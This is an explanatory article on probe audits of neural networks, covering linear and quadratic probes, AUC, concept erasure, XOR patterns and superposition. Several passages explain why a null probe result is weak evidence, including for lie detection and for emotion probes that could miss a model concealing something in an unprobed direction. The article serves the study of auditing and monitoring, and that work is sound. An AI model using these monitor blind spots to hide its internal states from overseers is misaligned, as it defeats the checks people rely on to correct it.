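# Probe audits of neural networks and what makes a represented feature hidden from them

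## What a probe audit asks of a model

A probe audit tests whether a neural network's internal activity contains information about a chosen concept. The auditor runs labelled inputs through the network, records the numbers one layer produces, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the concept can be read from that layer. A null result, in which the probe does no better than guessing, is much harder to interpret.

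Probing is a method in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks rather than their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists probes among the most widely used interpretability tools.

### Layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To compute each output number, a layer multiplies every input number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weights 2 and −1 and no constant, the input (3, 1) gives a total of 5, which ReLU leaves at 5, and the input (1, 4) gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Without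 such a function, a single layer could replace the whole stack, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights over many examples until the last layer's output matches the desired answers. Nobody decides by hand what the layers in between should compute, which is why those layers need auditing.

A layer's activation for an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. We can treat this list as a point in space. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 384 numbers fix a point in a space of 384 dimensions, where distance and direction still work as usual. A thousand texts give a cloud of a thousand points. A probe audit tests whether a simple rule can use location to pick out certain points, such as those for texts that mention a country.

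A small text classifier that the training organisation BlueDot released in 2026 is a convenient example. The walkthrough *One axis and two features* describes how an encoder first turns a short text into 384 numbers, which then pass through a five-layer ReLU network. The network has eight outputs, one for each yes-or-no feature, such as whether the text contains a number or mentions a food. BlueDot released the classifier as a public puzzle, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, because at one layer seven of the features each lie along a single direction in activation space, while the eighth does not.

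Large language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces an activation for each token. An auditor therefore has to choose a token position as well as a layer. A probe may easily read a concept from the activations at the end of a sentence but fail to read it at the start.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor begins with a concept and a way of labelling inputs for it. For "mentions a country", the auditor has to decide whether "Turkish coffee" counts, and whether "Georgia" does when the text could mean the American state. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that probing can only find concepts somebody has defined well enough to build good data for, so it never finds a feature that nobody was looking for. The labels also have to vary independently of other properties of the inputs.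 If the texts that mention countries happen to be longer than the rest, a probe can score well by detecting length. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a case of this kind, in which probes that had seemed to detect whether a statement was true did poorly on negated statements, and had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

Next the auditor runs every labelled input through the network and saves the activation at the chosen layer. The auditor then trains only the probe, keeping the network frozen throughout.

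The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the coordinates of the activation, and training picks the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels. Other probes draw curved boundaries or measure distance from a centre. Fitting a linear probe with the usual training objective is a convex problem, meaning that training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. So when a linear probe fails, the auditor can mostly rule out an unlucky training run as the cause.

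The auditor then scores the probe on inputs kept out of training. This step is essential because a linear probe in 384 dimensions can perfectly separate almost any 200 points under any labelling, even a random one. A probe can therefore score perfectly on its training texts even if the activations hold no information about the feature.

The last step is to compare the probe's score with what it would get if there were nothing to find. Chance can be too lenient a baseline, because probes can decode a good deal even from random layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies that found this by training probes on a randomised copy of the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports that probe error on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network. A probe that beats chance shows that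 the information is still present in the activations, but a comparison with an untrained network is needed to show that training had anything to do with it.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) audited four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters for lying. They used 100 to 3,000 queries per model and probes with 1,200 to 30,000 parameters. Having access to one hidden layer mattered most, while more data and bigger probes helped only modestly.

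### Accuracy, AUC and chance

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe labels correctly. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 5 texts in 100 mention a country, a probe that labels every text "no" is 95% accurate without using any information from the model.

AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) avoids this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two of ten texts mention a country. The probe gives those two scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives the other eight 0.6, 0.45, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

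If the auditor counts every score above 0.5 as a yes, the probe gets one positive right, misses the other and raises one false alarm, so eight of its ten answers are correct. Always answering no also gets eight right, so judged by accuracy the probe looks useless.

AUC compares the scores in pairs of one positive and one negative, and here there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The text with 0.9 outscores all eight negatives, and the text with 0.4 outscores six of them, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. The constant answer ties every pair, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 however rare the positives are. AUC also needs no cut-off, so a probe that ranks the texts well still gets a high AUC when 0.5 is the wrong threshold.

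However, chance is 0.5 only on average. Random scores on these ten texts would produce AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.24, so a result of 0.7 could easily be chance, and a null result from a test set this small is weak evidence. With 200 positives and 800 negatives, the standard deviation drops to about 0.02.

### Where linear probing came from

Probing is slightly older than its name. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in a language system, to see which grammatical properties the embeddings held. Alain and Bengio applied the same idea to image networks the next year. They called their linear classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network at once. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input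 to 31% at the last layer they tested, and rarely rose from one layer to the next.

The deeper layers were far easier to read, even though they couldn't hold more information about the picture than the earlier ones. Each layer works only from the output of the layer before, so it can keep or lose information but not add any. Alain and Bengio's explanation was that the network rearranges information into a convenient form. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside the raw computer code of an image file. The code holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

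### Three things "represents" can mean

"The model represents X" can mean that information about X is present in the activations, that a simple decoder such as a linear probe can extract it, or that the model uses it to produce its output.

A telephone directory shows the difference between information being present, being easy to read, and being used. Suppose an office has a directory sorted by surname, and somebody wants to know whose number has just rung. The name is in the book, but finding it means searching line by line, which is too slow for anyone in a hurry. A second directory with the same entries sorted by number adds no information, but it lets anyone find the name in seconds. If the receptionist answers every call without opening either book, the name is present and easy to read but has no effect on what the receptionist does.

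Presence alone shows little, because anything a reader could infer from a text is present, in this sense, in the text itself and in every layer that keeps the relevant part. A successful probe also shows that a probe of its kind can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. To establish use, an auditor needs to edit the activations and see whether the output changes.

Networks sometimes don't use information that a probe can decode from them. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could decode the depth of the nesting, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and which open bracket should close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the models' performance, but cutting the connection that carried the identity of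 the next bracket to close severely impaired it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar work on brains, in which researchers could decode the category of a seen object from much of the human visual system, but only some parts of it predicted how people sorted the objects.

A probe can also miss information that the model uses, which matters more for null results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) looked at vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the activations at the objects' positions. But replacing those activations with ones from another image flipped the model's answer. An auditor relying on the probe alone would have missed a part of the network that was driving the output.

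### Where a null result carries weight

In most published probing, researchers are looking for a feature, and if a probe fails they just try another layer. In some audits, though, everybody hopes the probe will find nothing.

Unlearning is the clearest case. Developers retrain a model to remove some particular knowledge, such as private or hazardous information, and keep the rest. Checking the model's outputs is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that after one unlearning method, an image classifier never gave the right answer for the class it was supposed to forget, but a linear probe on its activations still recovered that class 74.68% of the time. With another method, the probe recovered the class 46% of the time. This does not indicate a failure, because the right baseline here was a network retrained as a reference, not chance, and the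 probe's figure for that network was similar.

So auditors probe the model's internal layers, and if a probe finds nothing, they take that as evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this inference can be wrong. Earlier tests of one unlearning method had used linear probes on the middle layers with multiple-choice questions and found little knowledge left. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a decoder at each layer to write out full answers, and recovered sensitive content. In an example with a different unlearning method, they asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model answered 2004, but the decoder at a layer shortly before the output gave the correct year, 2005.

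Monitoring for traits raises the same difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview includes readings from emotion probes, which track directions in the activations associated with human emotion concepts such as desperation. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, objects that 171 such directions cover only part of the activation space, and that the probes cannot detect anything at right angles to all of them. If the readings stayed flat while the model was concealing something, it could be that nothing alarming was happening inside the model, or that something alarming was happening in a direction nobody had probed.

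Early users of probes often confidently treated a probe's failure as evidence that the information was absent. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper as saying that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Barez and colleagues now list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. But people who check for forgotten knowledge or hidden traits are trying to establish absence, so they cannot simply give the inference up. They still need to know what they can conclude when a probe finds nothing.

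## Linear probes and what they cannot see

No linear probe can do better than guessing when the inputs that have a feature and the inputs that lack it have the same average activation. If the two averages differ at all, some linear probe can do better. A few lines of calculus prove this.

### The logistic probe

The standard linear probe is a logistic regression. It starts from the weighted sum described earlier,

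score = w·h + b

where w·h is short for the sum of the weighted coordinates. It then converts the score into a probability that the input has the feature:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

Probes are usually trained to minimize log loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true labels. If the probe assigns probability p to the feature being present, the loss is −ln p for an input that has the feature and −ln(1 − p) for one that lacks it. When the feature is present, the loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The training algorithm computes the gradient, which is the slope of the average loss with respect to each weight, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

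The trained probe divides activation space at the points where the score is 0. These points form a straight line in two dimensions, a flat plane in three, and a flat 383-dimensional surface in 384. The weights w set the direction the surface faces, and b shifts it along that direction. Moving parallel to the surface doesn't change the score, so the probe reduces each activation to a single number, its position along w. Because the probability can only rise in that direction, no choice of weights can make it high at both ends and low in between.

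### When no linear probe beats a guess

A probe with all its weights at zero ignores the activation and gives every input the same probability. The best such constant is π, the share of inputs that have the feature. If 5% of texts mention a country, the best constant is 0.05, and its log loss is about 0.20. A linear probe has found something only if its log loss is lower than that.

Suppose we start at this constant guess and change the weights slightly. Let y be 1 for an input with the feature and 0 for one without. The loss on one input changes with the score at the rate p − y, and the score changes with the weights at the rate h, so the gradient for that input is (p − y)h. At the constant guess p equals π everywhere. Let m₁ be the average activation of the inputs with the feature, m₀ the average of those without, and m the average of all inputs, so that m = πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀. Then the average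 gradient is

πm − πm₁ = −π(1 − π)(m₁ − m₀)

Under log loss, some linear probe beats the constant guess π exactly when the two means m₁ and m₀ differ. If they differ, moving the weights w slightly from zero in the direction of m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope at w = 0 is zero in every direction of w. The slope in b is also zero, because π is already the best constant. Since log loss is convex in w and b, this point is its minimum, and no linear probe does better.

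Concept erasure edits activations so that classifiers can no longer read a chosen concept from them. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines a set of activations as guarded against a concept if no classifier of a given family predicts the concept better than a guess based on the label proportions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that activations are guarded against linear classifiers exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

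The proof that equal class means are enough to hide a feature from linear probes covers every convex loss, including log loss. It uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. So a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least what it would be if every member of the class sat at the class mean. If the two class means are equal, every input would then sit at the same point and get the same answer, so no linear probe can have a lower average loss than the best constant answer.

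Belrose and colleagues also show that the two class means are equal if and only if every coordinate has zero covariance with the label. An auditor can therefore check whether a linear probe would fail in this way by comparing these means, without training a probe.

Two classes can have the same mean and still differ in other ways. For example, a coordinate might track body temperature, with "abnormal temperature" as the feature. If fevers and chills are equally common and equally far from normal, the abnormal readings average out to a normal one, and a linear probe on that coordinate learns nothing. A rule based on the squared distance from normal would classify every case correctly. The same derivation applies to probes that use squares and products, with the averages of those terms replacing the means.

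In real data the class means rarely match exactly, and in principle even a tiny gap lets a linear probe beat a constant prediction, though the improvement may be too small to notice. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and the mean scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the AUC is only 0.53.

Removing surprisingly few dimensions from the activations is enough to make the class means equal. LEACE, the erasure method that Belrose and colleagues built on their theorem, removes just one direction for a yes-or-no concept. For parts of speech, with 18 categories, it removed 17 dimensions from the activations of the language model BERT. An older method, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction it found, removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier still did better than always guessing the most common category. After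 LEACE, a nonlinear probe can still use whatever the activations hold about the concept beyond the means.

### The XOR example

The smallest example in two dimensions has four points, one at each combination of 1 and −1. The feature is present when the coordinates have different signs. This pattern is called XOR, short for "exclusive or", because exactly one of them is positive.

| Activation (h₁, h₂) | Feature | h₁ − h₂ − 1 | Answer if above 0 means yes |
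|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | yes | 1 | yes |
| (−1, 1) | yes | −3 | no |
| (1, 1) | no | −1 | no |
| (−1, −1) | no | −1 | no |

The two points with the feature average to (0, 0), and so do the two without it. By the theorem, the best logistic probe gives all four a probability of 0.5. Its log loss is 0.69, and its AUC is 0.5 because every pair ties. Yet the activations determine the feature, because h₁h₂ is negative when the feature is present and positive when it is absent.

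In the plane given by the table's last two columns, a line can classify three of the four points correctly. Logistic training doesn't find this line because log loss depends on how wrong the one mistake is. The probe score h₁ − h₂ − 1 has a log loss of 0.31 on each of the three correct points and 3.05 on (−1, 1). The average is 1.00, which is worse than the 0.69 from a constant guess, and rescaling or shifting the score can't bring it below 0.69.

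Every linear score also has an AUC of exactly 0.5. Each point has an opposite with the same label, and once b is subtracted, their scores differ only in sign. So whenever a positive point scores higher than a negative one, the opposite of the positive point scores lower than the opposite of the negative one, and the two comparisons cancel. The feature is therefore hidden from linear probes under log loss and AUC, but not under accuracy, since a line can classify 75% of the points correctly.

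A network could use such a feature even though no linear probe can read it. Ravfogel and colleagues consider four clusters arranged like these points and a classifier that computes four linear scores and picks the highest. This classifier can identify the quadrant a point falls in, and a second linear classifier can then get the label from the quadrant. They tested the idea on BERT's activations for short biographies, after erasing gender so that linear classifiers were at most 2% more accurate than always guessing the majority. A two-stage classifier trained to recover gender needed only four to eight intermediate outputs to get almost all of it back. Whether language models arrange their own features this way when nothing has been erased is an empirical question.

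### How the score and the fitting change the verdict

The symmetry of the four XOR points gives every linear score an AUC of 0.5, but equal class means alone don't guarantee this. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem is about loss, while AUC measures ranking. Suppose a single coordinate is 1, 1 and −2 for three positive examples and 0 for three negative examples. Both classes average 0, so a fully trained logistic probe outputs a constant and has an AUC of 0.5. Using the coordinate itself as the score ranks two of the three positives above all the negatives, which gives an AUC of 0.67. So some linear score may rank the inputs better than chance even when a logistic probe has an AUC of 0.5.

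Conversely, a probe can look useless by log loss but perfect by accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a classifier that always gives the right label a probability just above one half. If that probability is 0.51, the classifier is always correct, but its loss is 0.67, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Ordinary training would enlarge the weights until the loss fell. But many auditors penalize large weights to prevent overfitting, and a heavy penalty can keep the probabilities close to one half.

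A linear probe's measured accuracy also depends on which data the auditor uses for fitting and testing. Suppose the auditor has only the four XOR points and tests on each point in turn after training on the other three. A line can separate any three of the points, but no line gets all four right, so a line that is right about the three training points must be wrong about the fourth, and the auditor records an accuracy of 0%. Other procedures give 50% or 75% on the same points.

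Testing a probe on the data used to erase a concept cannot confirm that the concept is gone. As He and colleagues note, LEACE equalises the class means on the data used to fit it, so a logistic probe trained and scored on those data gets 0.5 by construction. The means may differ again on new inputs.

A linear probe can also score at chance on a whole dataset when probes fit within parts of it would do well. In the XOR example, the second coordinate determines the feature among the points with h₁ = 1. It also does so among the points with h₁ = −1, but with the opposite sign, so the signal cancels when the two halves are pooled. He and colleagues found a milder version in hospital data. They took chest X-ray activations from image models and erased the linear information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which is closely associated with a collapsed lung. Across all patients, a probe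 for the tube did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which suggested that the erasure had worked. But probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor who suspects that a concept interacts with another property of the inputs should therefore fit and score probes within each group as well as overall.

### Features that share directions

A linear probe can also do badly on a feature that the network stores as a direction. Much interpretability work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits this hypothesis into two claims that people often treat as one.

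The first claim is linear representation. Each feature i has a direction aᵢ, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value zᵢ of its feature for the input:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

The second claim, linear accessibility, is that each feature zᵢ has a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is within a small error ε of zᵢ for every input under consideration.

With two features in two dimensions, a linear probe can read each feature separately even if their directions overlap. Suppose a text about cats adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (0.6, 0.8). The probe vector (1, −0.75) reads the cat feature perfectly, because a cat contributes 1 to its score and happiness contributes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The probe vector doesn't need to point along the cat direction, as long as it is at right angles to every other feature's direction and not to the cat direction.

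When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, linear probes cannot isolate every feature from the others. A probe for feature i with direction bᵢ picks up interference of size bᵢ·aⱼ from every other active feature j, where aⱼ is the direction that represents feature j. In an extreme case, three yes-or-no features share one coordinate, to which they add 1, 2 and 4. The activation is then a whole number from 0 to 7, and each number corresponds to one combination of features. For example, 5 means that only the first and third are present. All three features are linearly represented and fully recoverable, but the first is present at 1, 3, 5 and 7 and absent at 0, 2, 4 and 6, so no threshold comes close to separating the two sets. If all eight combinations are equally common, the AUC is 0.625 for the first feature and 1 for the third.

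Superposition works when only a few features are active at a time. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs to hold m features if at most k of them are active in any input. With nonlinear decoding, the classical answer is on the order of k log(m/k). For linear probes, they proved that k² log m dimensions are enough and that any arrangement of features needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), so the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of k.

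The required dimension d grows with k² because keeping the total interference from k active features below ε means each may contribute only ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be around k²/ε², and covering every pair of features adds a factor of log m. Choosing the directions more carefully doesn't remove the k² requirement. If d is too small, some probe picks up substantial interference from at least 2k other features, and at least k of those shift its reading in the same direction. An input with exactly k of these same-direction features active produces a false reading. Garg and colleagues prove the same limit for yes-or-no features read off with a threshold, and adding a ReLU to the probe doesn't help.

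*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many dimensions are needed to recover concepts with linear and nonlinear methods. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, it gives about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear. A typical language model layer has 4,096, so by these estimates linear probes on such a layer would fail where nonlinear methods succeed. But the estimates set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they only indicate the scale.

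The square law also guards against the worst possible combination of features, which an auditor may never encounter. Vompa (2026) proved in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that if the directions are random, on the order of k log m dimensions are enough to read a given set of active features correctly with high probability. With the constant again set to 1, that is about 1,400 dimensions for the same million concepts. A rough calculation also suggests that a probe for a single feature would seldom go wrong in 4,096 dimensions, since the combined interference from 100 random directions is typically about √(100/4,096), or 0.16, against a signal of 1.

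Directions in a trained network are not random, however. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This helps a probe as long as the two keep occurring together, but the probe could fail on a text about Christmas in July. More generally, Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that under superposition, a linear probe that is perfect on the combinations of features in its training data can fail on others. So an auditor who tests a probe on texts unlike its training texts may get a poor score for a feature that the network still represents as a direction.

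Overlap alone doesn't usually reduce a linear probe to chance. If a yes-or-no feature is linearly represented and varies independently of the other features, their effects average out, and the difference between the class means is exactly the feature's direction aᵢ. In the one-coordinate example, the means for the first feature are 4 and 3. Since they differ, some linear probe must beat the constant guess, however slightly. Other features can cancel the difference only if they are correlated with the probed feature in just the right way, and balancing the labels against them prevents this. So when an auditor has a large, well-balanced dataset and the class means still coincide, overlap is a poor explanation for the failed probe. Either the activations don't contain the feature, or they don't represent it as a direction.

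## Quadratic probes

A feature that a network doesn't store as a direction may still affect how widely the activations spread, or how their coordinates vary together. A quadratic probe can pick up both, because its score may include the square of every coordinate and the product of every pair:

score = hᵀAh + w·h + b

Here A is a matrix, a square table of weights with one row and one column per coordinate. The term hᵀAh is the sum of all the products hᵢhⱼ, each multiplied by its weight Aᵢⱼ. Since hᵢhⱼ and hⱼhᵢ are the same product, we can give both the same weight, which makes A symmetric. With two coordinates, the sum is then A₁₁h₁² + 2A₁₂h₁h₂ + A₂₂h₂². If A is all zeros, the probe is linear.

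For the XOR pattern, setting A₁₂ to −½ and every other weight to zero gives the score −h₁h₂, which is 1 at both points with the feature and −1 at both points without it. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded this pattern in 64 coordinates at random. Linear probes got 50.1% of the labels right, averaged over the two classes, and quadratic probes got all of them right.

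### Differences in spread and correlation

A quadratic probe is a linear probe whose inputs are the coordinates and all their products. The result about class means therefore still applies, and under log loss some quadratic probe beats the constant guess exactly when the classes differ in the average of some coordinate or product. If the mean activations are the same, the averages of the products differ only if the covariances do. So a feature is hidden from quadratic probes under log loss exactly when both classes have the same mean and covariance matrix. Training is still convex, so bad luck in training is still unlikely to explain a probe's failure.

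Suppose both classes are normally distributed around 0 along one axis, with a standard deviation of 3 when the feature is present and 1 when it is absent. A linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because a positive example is equally likely to fall on either side of a negative one.

The squared coordinate does much better. The positive example can be written as 3Z₁ and the negative one as Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal numbers. The positive example scores higher when |Z₂| is less than 3|Z₁|, which means that the point (Z₁, Z₂) lies within arctan 3, or about 71.6 degrees, of the Z₁ axis. This angle is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 90 degrees, so the AUC is 71.6/90, or about 0.795.

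If the classes are equally common, the best quadratic probe has the score (4/9)h² − 1.10, which is positive when h is more than 1.57 from 0. It correctly classifies 60% of the positives and 88% of the negatives. No probe could get a higher AUC from this coordinate, because many positives lie close to 0, where negatives are more common. A modest AUC from a quadratic probe can therefore mean that the classes overlap, and a more flexible probe won't necessarily improve on it.

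The correlation between coordinates can encode a feature even when no single coordinate does. Suppose two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each have the same distribution in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1, but their correlation is 0.8 when the feature is present and −0.8 when it is absent. No function of either coordinate alone could predict the label. A quadratic probe can use the product h₁h₂, which averages 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other. A smaller probe that includes the squares but omits the products would miss the feature.

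### Reading the fitted matrix

A fitted matrix with thousands of entries is hard to read directly, but we can break it into simpler parts. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, its eigenvectors, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue, such that

hᵀAh = λ₁(v₁·h)² + λ₂(v₂·h)² + … + λ_d(v_d·h)²

No products of different coordinates remain, so each term depends on the position along a single axis. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses this decomposition to interpret network layers whose outputs are quadratic in their inputs. It notes that, for any given number of directions, keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to the matrix.

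The signs of the eigenvalues determine the shape of the boundary. If all are negative, the score is highest at some centre and falls in every direction, so the probe predicts yes inside an ellipsoid. If all are positive, it predicts yes outside one. If the signs are mixed, the score is shaped like a saddle, rising from the centre along some axes and falling along others, and the boundary never closes. The XOR score −h₁h₂ is a saddle, with eigenvalue ½ along the diagonal where the coordinates have opposite signs and −½ along the other diagonal.

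One eigenvalue much larger than the rest suggests that the network encodes the feature along a single axis, as distance from a central value in either direction. *One axis and two features* solves BlueDot's puzzle with a quadratic boundary of this kind, on an axis whose sign already encodes another feature.

However, the sizes of the eigenvalues depend on the units. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 divides its entry on the diagonal of A by 100, so an eigenvalue can dominate only because the activations barely vary along its axis. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction before fitting avoids this. An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't change how many eigenvalues are positive or negative, so it preserves saddles. But noise can easily flip the sign of an eigenvalue near zero, so an auditor should refit on different samples before interpreting the small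 ones.

Researchers read quadratic forms out of language models well before this recent work. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether activations encode a sentence's parse tree, the diagram of which words depend on which. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store", though nearer in the sentence, is four links away. The probe learns a matrix B such that the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) approximates the tree distance between words i and j, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' activations. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post about the work, explains that this squared length is a quadratic form in hᵢ − hⱼ with A = BᵀB. A matrix built this way has no negative eigenvalues, so the squared length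 is never negative. Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for the language models ELMo and BERT, but not for simpler baselines.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, call that probe linear because B is a linear map. They tried more flexible distances with the same number of parameters. A polynomial version recovered more tree links than the original in two of six languages and fewer in the other four. A version whose distance levels off for words far apart recovered more links in all six, raising the share in English from 58.0% to 62.8%. It ranked the distances between all pairs of words better than the original in only three of the six. Part of its advantage may come from concentrating on close neighbours, which the link score counts.

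### Too many parameters

A quadratic probe on d coordinates has d(d + 1)/2 weights for squares and products, d linear weights and a constant. The table compares it with two smaller probes, a linear probe and one that adds a single product of two linear scores.

| Coordinates | Linear | Linear plus one product | Full quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 65 | 196 | 2,145 |
| 4,096 | 4,097 | 12,292 | 8,394,753 |

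A probe with over eight million parameters could fit almost any labelling of several million inputs, far more than an auditor is likely to have. Computing time is also a problem, even in small models. Lee and Kondor trained probes to tell singular from plural words in Pythia, a family of open language models. With 512 coordinates, the linear probe took 38 seconds and reached 91.9% accuracy, while the full quadratic probe took 44 minutes and reached 91.7%. With 768 coordinates, the quadratic probe didn't finish within their computing budget.

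One remedy is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The auditor might keep the top 64 and fit a quadratic probe with 2,145 parameters to those. But the method does not use the labels to choose directions. If the axis with standard deviations of 1 and 3 sat in a layer where a hundred other directions had standard deviations of 10, the projection would discard it, and the quadratic probe would score at chance on a feature it could otherwise have found. Lee and Kondor's singular–plural test shows such a loss in practice. On the largest of their three models, a quadratic probe on 64 components was 85.5% accurate, compared with 92.9% for a linear probe on all 1,024 coordinates.

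A low-rank probe keeps all the coordinates but builds A from a few directions. Lee and Kondor add products of two linear scores, of the form (u·h + a)(v·h + c). Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use weighted squares, λ(u·h)². A product of two linear scores in different directions has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so one product can form a saddle, while it takes two squares with weights of opposite sign to form one. The two papers' "rank 1" results are therefore not directly comparable.

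Low-rank probes can miss features that the network spreads thinly over many directions. Suppose a feature raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1 in each of 100 independent directions. The best single square has an AUC of 0.53, which is easy to mistake for chance in a small audit. The sum of all 100 squares has an AUC of about 0.83.

Fitting a low-rank probe is also a non-convex problem, so a probe may fail only because training stopped at a poor local optimum. Lee and Kondor tested this on the area of a rectangle, which a single product fits exactly. The full quadratic probe explained all of the variance, but the one-product probe explained 98.4%, a shortfall they attribute to training. The shortfall was small, but an auditor reporting a null result from a low-rank probe should train it from several starting points and try more than one rank.

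### Why polynomials

Lee and Kondor argue that the choice of squares and products over other curves follows from a fact about the last layer of a language model. The model's final step, the readout, computes a score for each possible next token as a weighted sum of the last activation's coordinates, usually plus a constant. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix and adjust the readout weights to compensate, the coordinates change but the scores, and therefore the model's behavior, stay the same.

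Lee and Kondor prove that this is the only freedom apart from a constant shift. Suppose two models with d coordinates in the last layer give the same scores on every input. The scores of d tokens with linearly independent readout weights give d independent equations for the activation's d coordinates, and these have exactly one solution. Since both models produce the same scores, one fixed matrix converts the first model's activations into the second's. The proof assumes that the activations and the readout weights each span all d dimensions. If the readout includes constants, they can absorb a shift of all the activations, so the conversion may also add a fixed list of numbers after multiplying by the matrix, which makes it an affine map.

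So a probe family shouldn't depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems a model uses. If some probe in the family can read a feature from one model, some probe in the family should give the same scores on the other. Lee and Kondor also require the family to be simple, meaning that every probe is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. They prove that the only families meeting both conditions, apart from the one containing only the zero function, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1, and quadratic probes are the family of degree 2.

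A single coordinate h shows why other functions are ruled out. Shifting or stretching h² gives a combination of h², h and 1, so the family doesn't grow. Stretching eʰ gives e²ʰ, e³ʰ and so on, and no finite list of functions can be combined to produce them all. Each shift of a ReLU moves its bend to a new place, so no finite list works there either. Squared distance from a centre keeps its form under shifts, but in two or more dimensions, stretching one axis turns its circular contours into ellipses.

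The theorem also counts against keeping only the few products that seem most useful. Lee and Kondor fitted a quadratic probe restricted to 50 squares and products, then changed the coordinates and kept the same 50 slots without retraining. The probe's predictions became far worse than always guessing the average. The full quadratic, with its weights converted to the new coordinates, reproduced its old scores to about eleven decimal places. The theorem doesn't cover the family of low-rank probes, because adding two of them can raise the rank. But that family is also independent of the coordinates, because an invertible linear map leaves the rank unchanged.

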